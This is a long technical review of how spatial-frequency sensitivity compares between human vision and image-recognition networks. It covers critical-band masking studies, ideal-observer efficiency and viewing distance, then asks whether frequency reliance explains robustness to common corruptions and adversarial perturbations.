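*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) uses a width that doesn't grow with overall sensitivity. It fits a new model to the answers of the same 14 people, then measures the channel between the two frequencies at which halving accuracy takes twice as much noise power as it does at the most sensitive frequency. This half-power width is 1.5 octaves, 50% wider than the earlier figure.

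They compare this with a width of "around four octaves" for networks, which they cite from the 2023 study and did not remeasure. The two widths are defined differently. On the earlier scale, doubling the noise power lowers the score by half a point, so we can read approximate half-power widths from the published curves.

| Observer | Width at half height, 2023 scale | Half-power width of the same curve |
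|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 2.3 octaves | 1.1 octaves |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 octaves | 1.9 octaves |
| ResNet-18 | 4.6 octaves | 2.0 octaves |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (limit 0.25) | 6.4 octaves | 2.8 octaves |
| People, 2023 average | 1.0 octave | 0.4 octaves |

On this definition, an ordinary ResNet's channel is about 2 octaves wide, compared with 1.5 for people in the new analysis. The conversion is only approximate because it depends on the shape of each curve near its peak, which is hard to determine from such coarse thresholds. The last row shows how large the error can be: for the same people, the conversion gives a half-power width of 0.4 octaves and the new analysis gives 1.5. Fitting the 2026 model to the networks' answers would give a proper comparison. Adversarial training still widens the channel in the converted figures, to 2.8 octaves from 1.9 for the matching network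 without it.

The estimated centre of the human channel also fell by an octave or more between the two studies, in the same people's data. The 2023 fit put it at 39.6 cycles per image. The 2026 study gives 14 cycles as typical in its demonstration, and 19 for brain areas whose preferred frequency it describes as closely matching behaviour. The band labels may be too high in both studies. The 2023 supplement describes the finest noise as covering 112 to 224 cycles per image, which is above the pixel grid's limit along each axis. If every label is too high by the same factor, correcting them would lower the centres but leave the widths in octaves unchanged.

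The main purpose of the 2026 study was to find where in the brain the narrow channel arises. Ten volunteers viewed ten pictures, with and without noise, while functional MRI recorded changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The researchers then tried to use the activity in each visual area to identify which picture a volunteer was seeing.

Noise alone activated the first visual area, V1, over about 2 octaves, and the ventral temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, over about 5. But the noise that stopped the researchers from identifying the picture covered about 2 octaves in both areas. The later area tolerated eight times as much noise power as V1 before accuracy halved. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas make it more resistant to noise.

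The volunteers were watching a dot at the centre of the screen and did not have to recognise anything. With one picture per category, the analysis identified particular photographs, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar bear as a bear. The contrast between 5 octaves and 2 is still a useful warning for studies of networks. A late stage can respond to noise over a wide range of frequencies even though much of that noise does not interfere with identifying the picture. A map of changes in a network's internal layers may therefore overstate the range of frequencies that cause errors.

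### Whether a wide channel is a fault

A wide channel might mean that a network lets in noise it should ignore, or that it uses more of the information in the picture. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*. They ran 18 networks and five ideal observers on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with pictures in filtered noise. An ideal observer is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information available for a task.

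The networks' critical bands were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell roughly as 1/f, with no band in the middle of the spectrum. A network with a perfect strategy for this task would therefore have a wider channel than real networks, and Peiris and colleagues conclude that networks leave much of the useful range unused.

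They also measured efficiency, the ratio of the signal energy the ideal observer needs to the energy the network needs. In white noise it was about 7 × 10⁻⁵, so the networks needed about 14,000 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or 120 times as much contrast. Convolutional networks can do far better on simpler tasks. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, found that a trained network matched an ideal observer at detecting certain patterns.

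People fall short of ideal observers too. Earlier work had found that human efficiency at recognising objects was below 10 percent, and Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*, tested whether poor use of high frequencies explains this. That figure and the one for networks come from very different tasks, so they don't show that people are a thousand times more efficient. An ideal observer is usually given every picture that can appear, and its advantage grows when the task involves 50,000 photographs instead of a few simple objects. If the ideal observers in the network study were given the photographs in advance, they only had to match them, while the networks had to classify photographs that were new to them.

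The brain-imaging study appeared shortly before the ideal-observer results. In it, Subramanian and colleagues accept that a 2-octave channel is "sub-optimal in an information-theoretic sense". They argue that human vision gives up information to gain robustness, and that broad tuning leaves networks vulnerable to attack.

A simple model shows that narrowing a channel need not make an observer more robust. Suppose that an observer adds up evidence from several octaves, with weight w_k on octave k, and that the picture supplies the same evidence s in each. Noise with standard deviation n in octave k disturbs the total by w_k·n. If recognition fails when this disturbance reaches a fraction c of the total evidence, the threshold n_k satisfies

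$$\frac{1}{n_k}=\frac{w_k}{c\,s\sum_j w_j},\qquad \sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}=\frac{1}{c\,s}$$

The sensitivities 1/n_k add up to the same total however the observer distributes its weights. An observer that uses only one octave is highly sensitive to noise there and unaffected by noise in the other six. If it uses all seven equally, noise in any band does some harm, but it takes seven times as much to cause failure as it would for the observer that relies on that band alone.

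In the fitted curves, ResNet-50 differs from people in its total sensitivity as well as in how that sensitivity is spread across frequencies. Its sensitivities add up to more than 100 in these units, while the human total is between about 25 and 56, depending on the values assumed for the five bands where people never reached the threshold. A network with ResNet-50's total and a one-octave channel would fail at very low levels of noise inside that octave. Under this model, people do better mainly because their total is lower, and channel width only determines which noise is harmful.

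### Viewing distance and human contrast sensitivity

A person's distance from the screen determines which frequencies in an image they can see. According to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025), human contrast sensitivity (the inverse of the faintest contrast a person can detect) peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. It falls at higher frequencies because of the eye's optics and the spacing of its light-sensitive cells, and at lower frequencies because neighbouring cells inhibit one another.

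The same noise bands reach very different parts of this range at two picture sizes.

| Band centre (cycles per image) | Picture 3 degrees wide | Picture 12 degrees wide |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 cycles per degree | 0.6 cycles per degree |
| 14 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 56 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| 112 | 37.3 | 9.3 |

When an image spans 12 degrees of the visual field, 28 cycles per image is near the peak of human sensitivity, and noise at 112 cycles is easy to see. When the image spans 3 degrees, 112 cycles per image is close to the limit of human eyesight. Noise in the top band would then have little effect on people because they could barely see it, and the upper edge of their channel would reflect the eye's optics instead of how they recognise objects.

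The 14 people in the masking experiment viewed the pictures on their own screens, from uncontrolled distances. Cai and colleagues take 60 pixels per degree as typical of modern monitors, which would make a 224-pixel picture 3.7 degrees wide and put the top band at 30 cycles per degree. The pictures shown in the scanner were about 10.6 degrees wide, judging by the screen's dimensions. A laboratory experiment at two or more fixed distances would show how much of the human channel's upper edge comes from eyesight.

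The low-frequency edge needs another explanation, because contrast sensitivity describes patterns that are only just visible. When patterns are well above the threshold of visibility, people see those of equal physical contrast as about equally strong at any frequency, an effect called contrast constancy. The strongest coarse noise in the masking experiment is obvious, yet people still recognise the object.

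Exposure time also matters, because brief presentation shifts human sensitivity towards lower frequencies. Wolff and colleagues used this shift to explain why blurring a network's input makes its answers more like people's. In the benchmark they used, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern to interrupt further processing. At that exposure, a 1979 model of contrast sensitivity looks roughly like a low-pass filter.

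They measured error consistency, which is how often a network and a person are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies predict. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and pairs of people average 0.43. For a large CLIP model, a Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels raised consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Using the human contrast sensitivity curve as the filter gave 0.365. They also optimised a filter freely for consistency. Like the blur, it was low-pass, and it reached 0.38, but they trained and tested it on the same pictures.

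Some of the gain in consistency may come from matching human accuracy. The blur lowered the model's accuracy on the benchmark from 78 to 72 percent, the human average. The maximum possible consistency is 0.84 for two observers with those accuracies and 1 for two with equal accuracy. If the model had kept the same share of the maximum, the match in accuracy alone would have raised its consistency from 0.28 to about 0.33. This estimate is rough because the benchmark averages over many conditions. Lower accuracy is not enough by itself, because high-pass filters also reduced accuracy but gave low consistency.

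The blur result is hard to reconcile with a human channel centred at 39.6 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel picture, a 2.5-pixel blur leaves only 2 percent of the amplitude at that frequency, so the filter that best matched human answers would remove most of what people supposedly use. At 19 cycles, the centre given in the brain-imaging study, 41 percent remains. The short exposure could explain some of the conflict, since people in the masking experiment could look for as long as they liked.

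### Masking and removal give different answers in people

Removing frequencies and masking them give different channels, even in people. Majaj and colleagues found this disagreement using letters, and Subramanian and colleagues note it but leave it for later work.

Parish and Sperling (1991) used the removal approach, showing people capital letters filtered to bands two octaves wide and comparing their performance with an ideal detector's. People's raw performance improved as the bands moved to higher frequencies, but so did the ideal detector's, mainly because higher octaves contain more frequencies. Relative to the ideal detector, human efficiency was zero in the lowest band, peaked at 42 percent at 1.5 cycles per letter height, and was about 10 percent in the highest band.

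People can therefore identify letters from frequencies well away from the ones they use best. Masking leaves the rest of the letter intact, and a person may keep using a preferred band even when it is noisy, so this test finds the frequencies that an observer normally depends on. When frequencies are removed, people have to use whatever remains, so that test finds the range that an observer can use when necessary. For the same reason, people's success with the band-pass photographs that Yoshihara and colleagues showed them is compatible with a narrow channel for ordinary pictures.

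The useful band also depends on the object. *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers* (Gold, Bennett and Sekuler, 1999) found that changing the centre frequency affected letters and faces differently. Averaging over 16 categories to get a single channel could hide similar differences, for example between bicycles and bears.

The two methods also give different results for viewing distance. Parish and Sperling found equal efficiency over a 32-fold range of frequencies at the eye, so efficiency depended on the number of cycles per letter. In masking experiments, the most damaging frequency follows a power law with an exponent of two thirds, according to the brain-imaging study, so it is constant neither in cycles per degree nor in cycles per image. If that law holds for photographs, shrinking a picture from 12 degrees to 3 would raise the channel's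 centre by a factor of about 2.5 in cycles per degree and lower it by a factor of 1.6 in cycles per image. Researchers therefore need to report the picture size with any centre frequency for people, whichever unit they use.

### White noise and noise with a natural spectrum

Noise that covers the whole spectrum gives a simpler test of whether the budget determines if people or networks are more robust. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) compared 20 people with eight standard-trained convolutional networks on 800 grey photographs from 16 categories. The study used white noise and noise made by scrambling the phases of the photographs' average spectrum, which keeps the natural 1/f fall-off.

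Each picture was mixed with noise in the proportion w to 1 − w, and the threshold is the value of w at which accuracy reached 50 percent. A lower threshold means the observer tolerates more noise. The last column gives the ratio of noise to picture at each threshold, (1 − w)/w.

| Observer and noise | Threshold w | Noise relative to picture |
|---|---|---|
| People, white noise | 0.255 | 2.9 |
| People, natural-spectrum noise | 0.315 | 2.2 |
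| Networks, white noise | 0.535 | 0.87 |
| Networks, natural-spectrum noise | 0.446 | 1.24 |

People were more robust than the networks under both kinds of noise, but their lead was larger under white noise. They tolerated about 3.4 times as much white noise as the networks, and about 1.8 times as much noise with a natural spectrum. Each ratio compares people and networks under the same kind of noise, so apart from the small effect of clipping, it doesn't depend on how strong one kind was compared with the other.

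People found the natural-spectrum noise harder, while seven of the eight networks found the white noise harder. This reversal depends on the relative strength of the two kinds of noise, and Jang and colleagues did not match their power. If the natural-spectrum noise had been more than about 1.4 times as strong, it would have been harder for the average network as well. The reversal fits the masking results, since white noise has most of its energy in the top octave, where noise disturbs networks but hardly disturbs people.

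After Jang and colleagues trained a VGG-19 network on clean pictures and on pictures with both kinds of noise, it outperformed all 20 people under both. Like people, it did worse with natural-spectrum noise. It also predicted how much noise people could tolerate on individual pictures better than a copy with standard training did. The correlation was 0.53 for the noise-trained network and 0.24 for the copy, but 0.94 between two halves of the human group.

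Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, report that many recent models outperform people at recognizing objects in pictures with noise in limited frequency bands. They credit larger models, altered training images, and the information about meaning in very large datasets. The dilemma in the title is that a model can beat people on such a benchmark without seeing as people do, so they call for tests that measure how closely models match human vision. The abstract gives no accuracies or channel widths, so it doesn't show whether the models that beat people have narrow channels or are simply less sensitive to noise in every band.

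## Whether frequency sensitivity explains robustness

Networks that respond differently to spatial frequency often differ in robustness as well, but a training method can change both properties without either causing the other. A better test is to deliberately shift a network's sensitivity towards certain frequencies and see whether its robustness changes. Researchers have studied correlations and run interventions for both common corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, and adversarial perturbations. The correlations are often strong, but the interventions have had smaller and less consistent effects.

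### Corruptions that noise training helps and harms

Yin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. To describe a corruption C, they subtracted each original image X from its corrupted version and computed the share of the difference's energy that passes a high-pass filter H:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

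They averaged this share over images and severities and compared it with each network's change in accuracy relative to a standard-trained one. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training improved accuracy more on corruptions with a larger share, but lowered it on those with a small share, such as fog and reduced contrast. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five severities. Every image passes through a fixed low-pass filter before reaching the "low-pass" network.

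| Test images | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
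| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

"High-frequency" is used loosely here. H is Yin and colleagues' usual square filter, 27 cells wide on a 32-cell spectrum. It removes only coefficients whose horizontal or vertical frequency is at most 2 cycles per image. White noise scores about 71 percent. The measure mostly separates corruptions that change very coarse structure from the others.

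Some of the losses in the table come from lower clean accuracy. Reduced contrast lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.3 points from its own clean accuracy, less than the standard network's 14.0-point drop. But fog lowers accuracy by 6.3 points for the standard network, 14.6 for the adversarially trained one and 21.8 for the noise-trained one.

The low-pass network is better evidence than the noise-trained one that frequency sensitivity affects robustness, because it was never trained on noise. Removing high frequencies was enough to improve its accuracy on noise and blur and to lower it on fog and contrast. Although the 15-cell-wide filter let through just 22 percent or so of the energy of white noise, accuracy on shot noise rose only to 74.5 percent, compared with 92.3 percent after noise training. The filter did better than noise training on glass blur and pixelation.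 A shift to low frequencies can therefore account for the gains on some blurs, but noise training probably also makes a network more tolerant of noise at the frequencies it still uses.

On ImageNet, the opposite intervention, a high-pass filter, had the effects that the frequency explanation predicts. It raised accuracy on fog from 57.2 to 64.6 percent and on reduced contrast from 44.5 to 49.1, and lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9 to 39.8. On CIFAR-10, though, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption.

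AutoAugment improved performance on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations. A network can therefore become more robust to both fog and noise.

The result also depends on how one averages the corruptions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened the mean corruption error, a common summary score, from 100 to 108. That score divides each corruption's error by the baseline network's error before averaging. Fog error rose from 10 to 27 percent, a ratio of 2.7, whereas halving even a large error on noise only lowers its ratio from 1 to 0.5.

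### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If a corruption's spectrum determined which training helps against it, training on noise with fog's spectrum should prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues made such noise by adding all the gratings, each with a random, normally distributed strength whose spread matched that grating's typical strength in the fog corruption. They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on fog.

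| Fog severity | Standard training | Fog-noise training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The loss grew from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the heaviest. Averaged over severities, the network scored 75.5 percent, only slightly better than the 71.9 percent of the network trained on white noise. Yet its heat map showed improved robustness to gratings at low frequencies, where fog has most of its energy. Anyone who chose between the two networks by the low-frequency part of their heat maps would have picked the one that did worse in fog.

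A power spectrum doesn't show how the change relates to the image. In a simple model, fog replaces a fraction t of the light from each point with haze of brightness a, so a pixel value x becomes (1 − t)x + ta. The change is t(a − x), which contains a faint negative copy of the image. Fog therefore lowers contrast and lightens dark objects. Fog noise leaves the image's own contrast alone and adds an unrelated pattern that darkens the image as often as it lightens it.

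Two corruptions with the same power spectrum can affect a classifier differently. Halving an image's contrast changes each Fourier coefficient F to F/2, a difference of amplitude |F|/2. Noise with the same spectrum as that difference leaves F in place and adds a random coefficient of typical size |F|/2. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the coefficients and chooses between two classes by its sign. Halving the contrast halves the sum and never changes its sign, but the noise changes the sign whenever its contribution is opposite in sign to the original sum and larger in magnitude. A neural network with fixed internal thresholds could instead tolerate the noise and fail when the contrast is halved.

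Phase also determines where the energy lies in the image. Any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has a flat average spectrum, whether it changes every pixel slightly or turns a few pixels black or white, as impulse noise roughly does. Training can still affect these kinds of noise differently. When Soklaski and colleagues added gratings to AugMix, accuracy on several kinds of noise improved by a wide margin at the highest severity, but accuracy on impulse noise got worse.

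Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason for the fog result. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. This explanation is compatible with the others. A network trained on coarse noise may come to rely more on fine detail, which fog makes fainter.

Training on other corruptions hardly helped either. Yin and colleagues trained on the other corruptions they could implement and got 90.6 percent accuracy on fog, compared with 90.0 percent for standard training. The training corruptions included reduced contrast and brightness changes, which, like fog, act mainly at low frequencies.

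### Predicting errors from overlapping spectra

A recent study of vision-language models uses spectra to predict robustness for each question and corruption. Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, start from the model's attention, the weights with which the words of a question draw on different patches of the picture. They average these weights into one map over the grid of patches, take its Fourier transform, add up the power in rings, and scale the result to sum to 1. This gives a curve W(ω) over frequency bands ω. For a corruption p, they compute the power spectrum ΔF of the pixel changes in the same number of bands. Their predictor is

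$$S=\sum_{\omega}W(\omega)\,\Delta F_p(\omega)$$

Bucarelli and colleagues report that the correct answer's log-probability changes most when the two spectra overlap, and that the relation is approximately linear with no parameters fitted to the model's behaviour. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on questions about photographs and computer-generated scenes. Padding a question with polite filler reduced the variance of these changes by 70 to 81 percent in the 8-billion-parameter models. They attribute this reduction to a broader W.

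The predictor depends on the total energy of the corruption, because ΔF is not scaled to sum to 1. A stronger corruption therefore gets a higher score even if W is the same in every band. Comparing S with a version that uses a flat W would show how much the attention spectrum adds to the prediction.

The two spectra probably also refer to different frequencies. The patch grid for the photographs is 12 by 16, so the attention map can vary by at most 6 cycles along one side and 8 along the other, or 10 diagonally, while the pixels can carry much finer patterns. Unless the code first shrinks the image to the patch grid, the top band of W describes fairly coarse variation in attention, whereas the top band of ΔF describes the finest detail in the picture. Attention to a patch also lets through whatever detail the patch contains. "Filter" is only an analogy here, because multiplying an image by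 a spatial map mixes the image's frequencies.

The padding experiment intervenes on the question, so it shows that wording affects stability, but it doesn't isolate the attention spectrum as the cause. W is computed from an average that includes the filler words, so it could change even if the model treated the real question exactly as before. Bucarelli and colleagues also acknowledge a ceiling effect. With padding, the correct answer starts with a log-probability close to the maximum of zero, where the same disturbance produces a smaller numerical change. They point out that padding also widened the gap between the correct answer and its best competitor, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole effect.

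### Low frequencies and adversarial robustness

The most common proposed explanation for robustness to adversarial perturbations is that robust networks rely on low frequencies. Li and colleagues (2023) argued for this explanation in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*. According to *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, they found that networks trained to match brain activity relied more on low frequencies. They also reported that placing a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network can make it more robust, and that a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels helped most.

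The filter experiment changes the network directly, but it also changes the attack. If the filter multiplies a frequency by h, the gradient that reaches the image at that frequency is multiplied by h as well. An attacker who follows the gradient gets a weaker signal at high frequencies, during both training and testing. Some of the gain in robustness is real, since the filter weakens fine perturbations before they reach the network. But later layers could learn to amplify whatever the filter weakened, an objection Krishnamachari and colleagues raise against smoothing a network's kernels.

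*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tests the proposal with correlations and interventions. It starts with ResNet-18 networks that an earlier project had trained to classify 50 ImageNet categories while matching their next-to-last layer to human brain activity, measured with functional MRI. Seven networks were each matched to a different brain region, from the first visual area, V1, to the temporal-occipital area, TO, late in the recognition pathway. Three controls were matched to random signals or to brain responses to the wrong pictures, and a baseline was trained without any matching. Networks matched to later regions were more robust.

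To measure reliance on each frequency band, the researchers attacked the networks with PGD at a limit of 4/255, kept the successful perturbations (about 1,945 per network), and computed how their power was divided among octaves. They then computed the rank correlation between change from the baseline and gain in robustness across the ten other networks.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain | p-value |
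|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

Noise in the 28–56 band disturbed people most in the 2023 masking study. A correlation of 0.98 over ten networks means that the two rankings are the same except that two pairs of neighbouring networks are swapped. Other attacks and perturbation sizes gave very similar frequency profiles.

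These correlations provide less independent information than the table suggests. The shares in all bands add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one band's share must lower the share of at least one other. The study tested six bands, and the result for 7–14 cycles would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The ten networks also fall into a guided group and a control group. Any property that brain guidance changes in step with the brain region used would correlate with robustness, whether or not it affects robustness.

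### Training towards one band

The researchers next trained new ResNet-18 networks to rely on chosen bands. They kept the phases of the Fourier coefficients inside the band and scrambled those outside it, without changing any amplitude. A mask M between 0 and 1 controls the mixture of the original phase φ and a random phase φ_r:

$$\varphi'=\arg\left(M e^{i\varphi}+(1-M)e^{i\varphi_r}\right)$$

The altered images keep their 1/f spectrum, but only the chosen band shows where edges and objects are. Scrambling the other bands makes them misleading, whereas filtering would only have removed them. Most conditions had a weak version, with 30 percent of the training images altered, and a strong version, with 50 percent altered. Each condition had five networks with different random starting weights, and all tests used ordinary images.

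| Training images | Adversarial robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Only 28–56 cycles intact | Clearly lower, and lower still in the strong version |
| Only frequencies below 3.5 cycles intact | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies intact, by Gaussian masks | Similar or slightly higher |
| A mixture of the first two kinds of image | Lower |
| Only 28–56 cycles scrambled | Lower |
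| Only frequencies below 3.5 cycles scrambled | Lower by a larger amount |

The first row contradicts a causal reading of the 0.98 correlation. The training shifted these networks as intended, since attacks on them put more of their power in the target band. But the networks became easier to fool. Combining the two bands brought the frequency profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks, but robustness still fell.

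The frequency scale in the mask's published formula needs checking. The formula centres the mask at 4.5 octaves on a scale of log₂ f. If f is in cycles per image, the centre is about 23 cycles, which is below the target band. If the octaves are counted up from 1.75 cycles, the centre of the lowest band in the masking study, the mask's centre is 39.6 cycles, which is the published centre of the human channel. The measured shift towards 28–56 cycles suggests that the code uses the second scale.

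The low-frequency result is weakly positive, so the researchers compared how far networks shifted towards low frequencies with how much robustness they gained. They trained two more sets of networks with a recipe close to the one used for brain guidance. Networks biased towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far as the brain-guided ones but were no more robust than any of them. Networks trained with a mixture of Gaussian masks shifted up to four times as far but were only as robust as the network guided by the brain region LO, which had barely changed its reliance on low frequencies. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of robustness, a larger shift should have brought a larger gain.

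The strong mixture condition also altered more images than its label suggests. It applied each of its four masks with a probability of 0.2, so it altered 80 percent of the images instead of 50. Comparisons with the other strong conditions therefore do not separate the effect of the choice of frequencies from the effect of the number of altered images.

The study also compared the networks' representations with one person's brain responses to 1,000 pictures. For each network and brain region, it measured how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed, then correlated the network's differences with the brain region's. Most frequency-biased networks matched the brain no better than the baseline did, while the brain-guided networks matched it much better. The researchers conclude that brain guidance teaches a network which features to use, and that the shift in frequency sensitivity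 is a by-product.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Scrambling images trains a whole network to rely less on certain bands, while cells in the visual system each have their own preferred frequencies, as the researchers note. Scrambling may also lower accuracy before any attack, which would reduce their robustness score, the area under the accuracy curve from 1/255 to 7/255. The experiment does rule out the claim that moving a network's sensitivity into the 28–56 band is enough to make it robust.

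### Summing or averaging the perturbation spectra

The study reports that perturbation power rises towards high frequencies in every network. Its results section describes this power as summed around each ring of equal frequency, but its methods section describes it as averaged. As with gradient spectra, the rise shows a real preference for fine detail only if the study averaged the power, since sums rise even when the spectrum is flat.

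Averaging the power in each ring, instead of summing it, can even reverse the sign of a change in one band's share. The three octaves from 14 to 112 cycles have coefficients in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 and rings in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. If the baseline's perturbations have a flat spectrum, the middle octave holds 4/21 of the summed power, or 19 percent, and 2/7 of the area under the averaged curve, or 29 percent. If another network has 4, 1.2 and 0.7 times the baseline's power per coefficient in the three octaves, the middle octave's share rises from 19 to 24 percent with sums but falls from 29 to 26 percent with averages. This pattern, with more power at low and middle frequencies and less at the top, resembles the one reported for the brain-guided networks.

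The choice between summing and averaging power matters most below 3.5 cycles. That region has about 38 of the 50,176 coefficients, so for a flat spectrum it would contain less than 0.1 percent of the summed power but almost 3 percent of the area under an averaged curve. Switching methods could change the correlations, but it wouldn't change the fall in robustness after training towards the 28–56 band, which doesn't depend on the spectra.

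### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

The penalty behind Krishnamachari and colleagues' "low", "medium" and "all" networks changes frequency sensitivity without altering the training images. It enters the training loss with a weight λ:

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda L_{\text{frequency}}$$

For the "low" network, the penalty is the share of the gradient's power above a third of the highest frequency along each axis. The "medium" network and a fourth, "high" network have corresponding penalties, and the penalty for the "all" network falls as the power spreads more evenly over the rings. This method can produce networks that training on filtered images cannot. For example, a network trained on images filtered to keep only the middle band of frequencies reached 34 percent accuracy on complete CIFAR-10 images, while the "medium" network reached 91 percent.

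The clearest gain is on blurred images. When a low-pass filter removed everything above 5 cycles per image, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 18.6 percent, while the "low" network's accuracy was 78.3 percent. On clean images, the "low" network was 7.8 points less accurate than the standard one. On 224-pixel photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, this loss disappeared or became a gain, but the results for corruptions are harder to explain by frequency. The table gives accuracy in percent at the second of five severities.

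| Network | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Low, λ = 0.5 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Low, λ = 1 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| High, λ = 0.5 | 87.3 | 60.4 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| High, λ = 1 | 86.9 | 56.3 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| All, λ = 0.5 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 53.0 |
| All, λ = 1 | 85.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Noise training | 84.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
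| Adversarial training | 81.8 | 58.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

At λ = 1, the "low" network does much better on blur than the "high" one, as expected. But raising λ from 0.5 to 1 turns the "all" network's 15-point gain on fog into a 4-point loss, and the "high" network's gain also becomes a loss. Krishnamachari and colleagues had picked 0.5 as the smallest value that produced the intended frequency profile, so something other than that profile must affect accuracy on fog, perhaps the strength of the penalty or variation between training runs.

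Adversarial training and the "low" penalty both produce networks that are most sensitive to low frequencies, but these networks can perform very differently on fog, a low-frequency corruption. At λ = 1, the "low" network scores 46.7 percent on fog and the adversarially trained network scores 13.7 percent, although their clean accuracies differ by only 2 points. The two networks also differ in absolute sensitivity, and they may use different features from the low-frequency band.

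### Training on gratings and testing on gratings

Another way to target frequencies is to add the gratings of a Fourier heat map to the training images, as Soklaski and colleagues did within AugMix. Adding gratings to standard training cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0 to 18.1 percent. Adding them to full AugMix training cut it only from 10.9 to 9.9 percent, which means much of their benefit overlaps with that of the other alterations. Clean error rose slightly in both cases. At the highest severity on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy improved by more than 10 points on some noise and digital corruptions but fell on reduced contrast and impulse noise.

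Vaish and colleagues add a different random grating to each colour channel and draw its strength from an exponential distribution, so strong gratings are rare. The network classifies the ordinary and the altered images in parallel and learns from the average of the two losses. Convolutional networks also keep separate normalisation statistics for the two kinds of image. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for standard training with and without gratings.

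| Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.9 → 68.2 | 75.6 → 76.5 |
| ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions include sine-wave patterns | 34.8 → 41.7 | 39.9 → 47.6 |
| ImageNet-C, common corruptions | 32.9 → 35.9 | 39.2 → 46.2 |
| ImageNet-3DCC, corruptions based on scene geometry | 34.9 → 37.1 | 41.2 → 46.2 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 33.1 → 32.8 | 36.2 → 38.1 |
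| ImageNet-v2, newly collected photographs | 64.3 → 63.7 | 70.8 → 72.0 |

Both networks gain the most accuracy on the benchmark that contains patterns similar to the training gratings, and they gain less, or lose some, on images with no added pattern. ResNet-50 still gains a lot on ordinary corruptions, so the method does more than teach a network to ignore gratings.

The gratings may not account for all of the improvement in robustness. When Vaish and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the altered images without the parallel arrangement, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 33.3 percent, 0.4 points above standard training, while the full method gained 3.0 points. The full method also needs about twice as much computation as standard training, because each step processes an ordinary and an altered batch.

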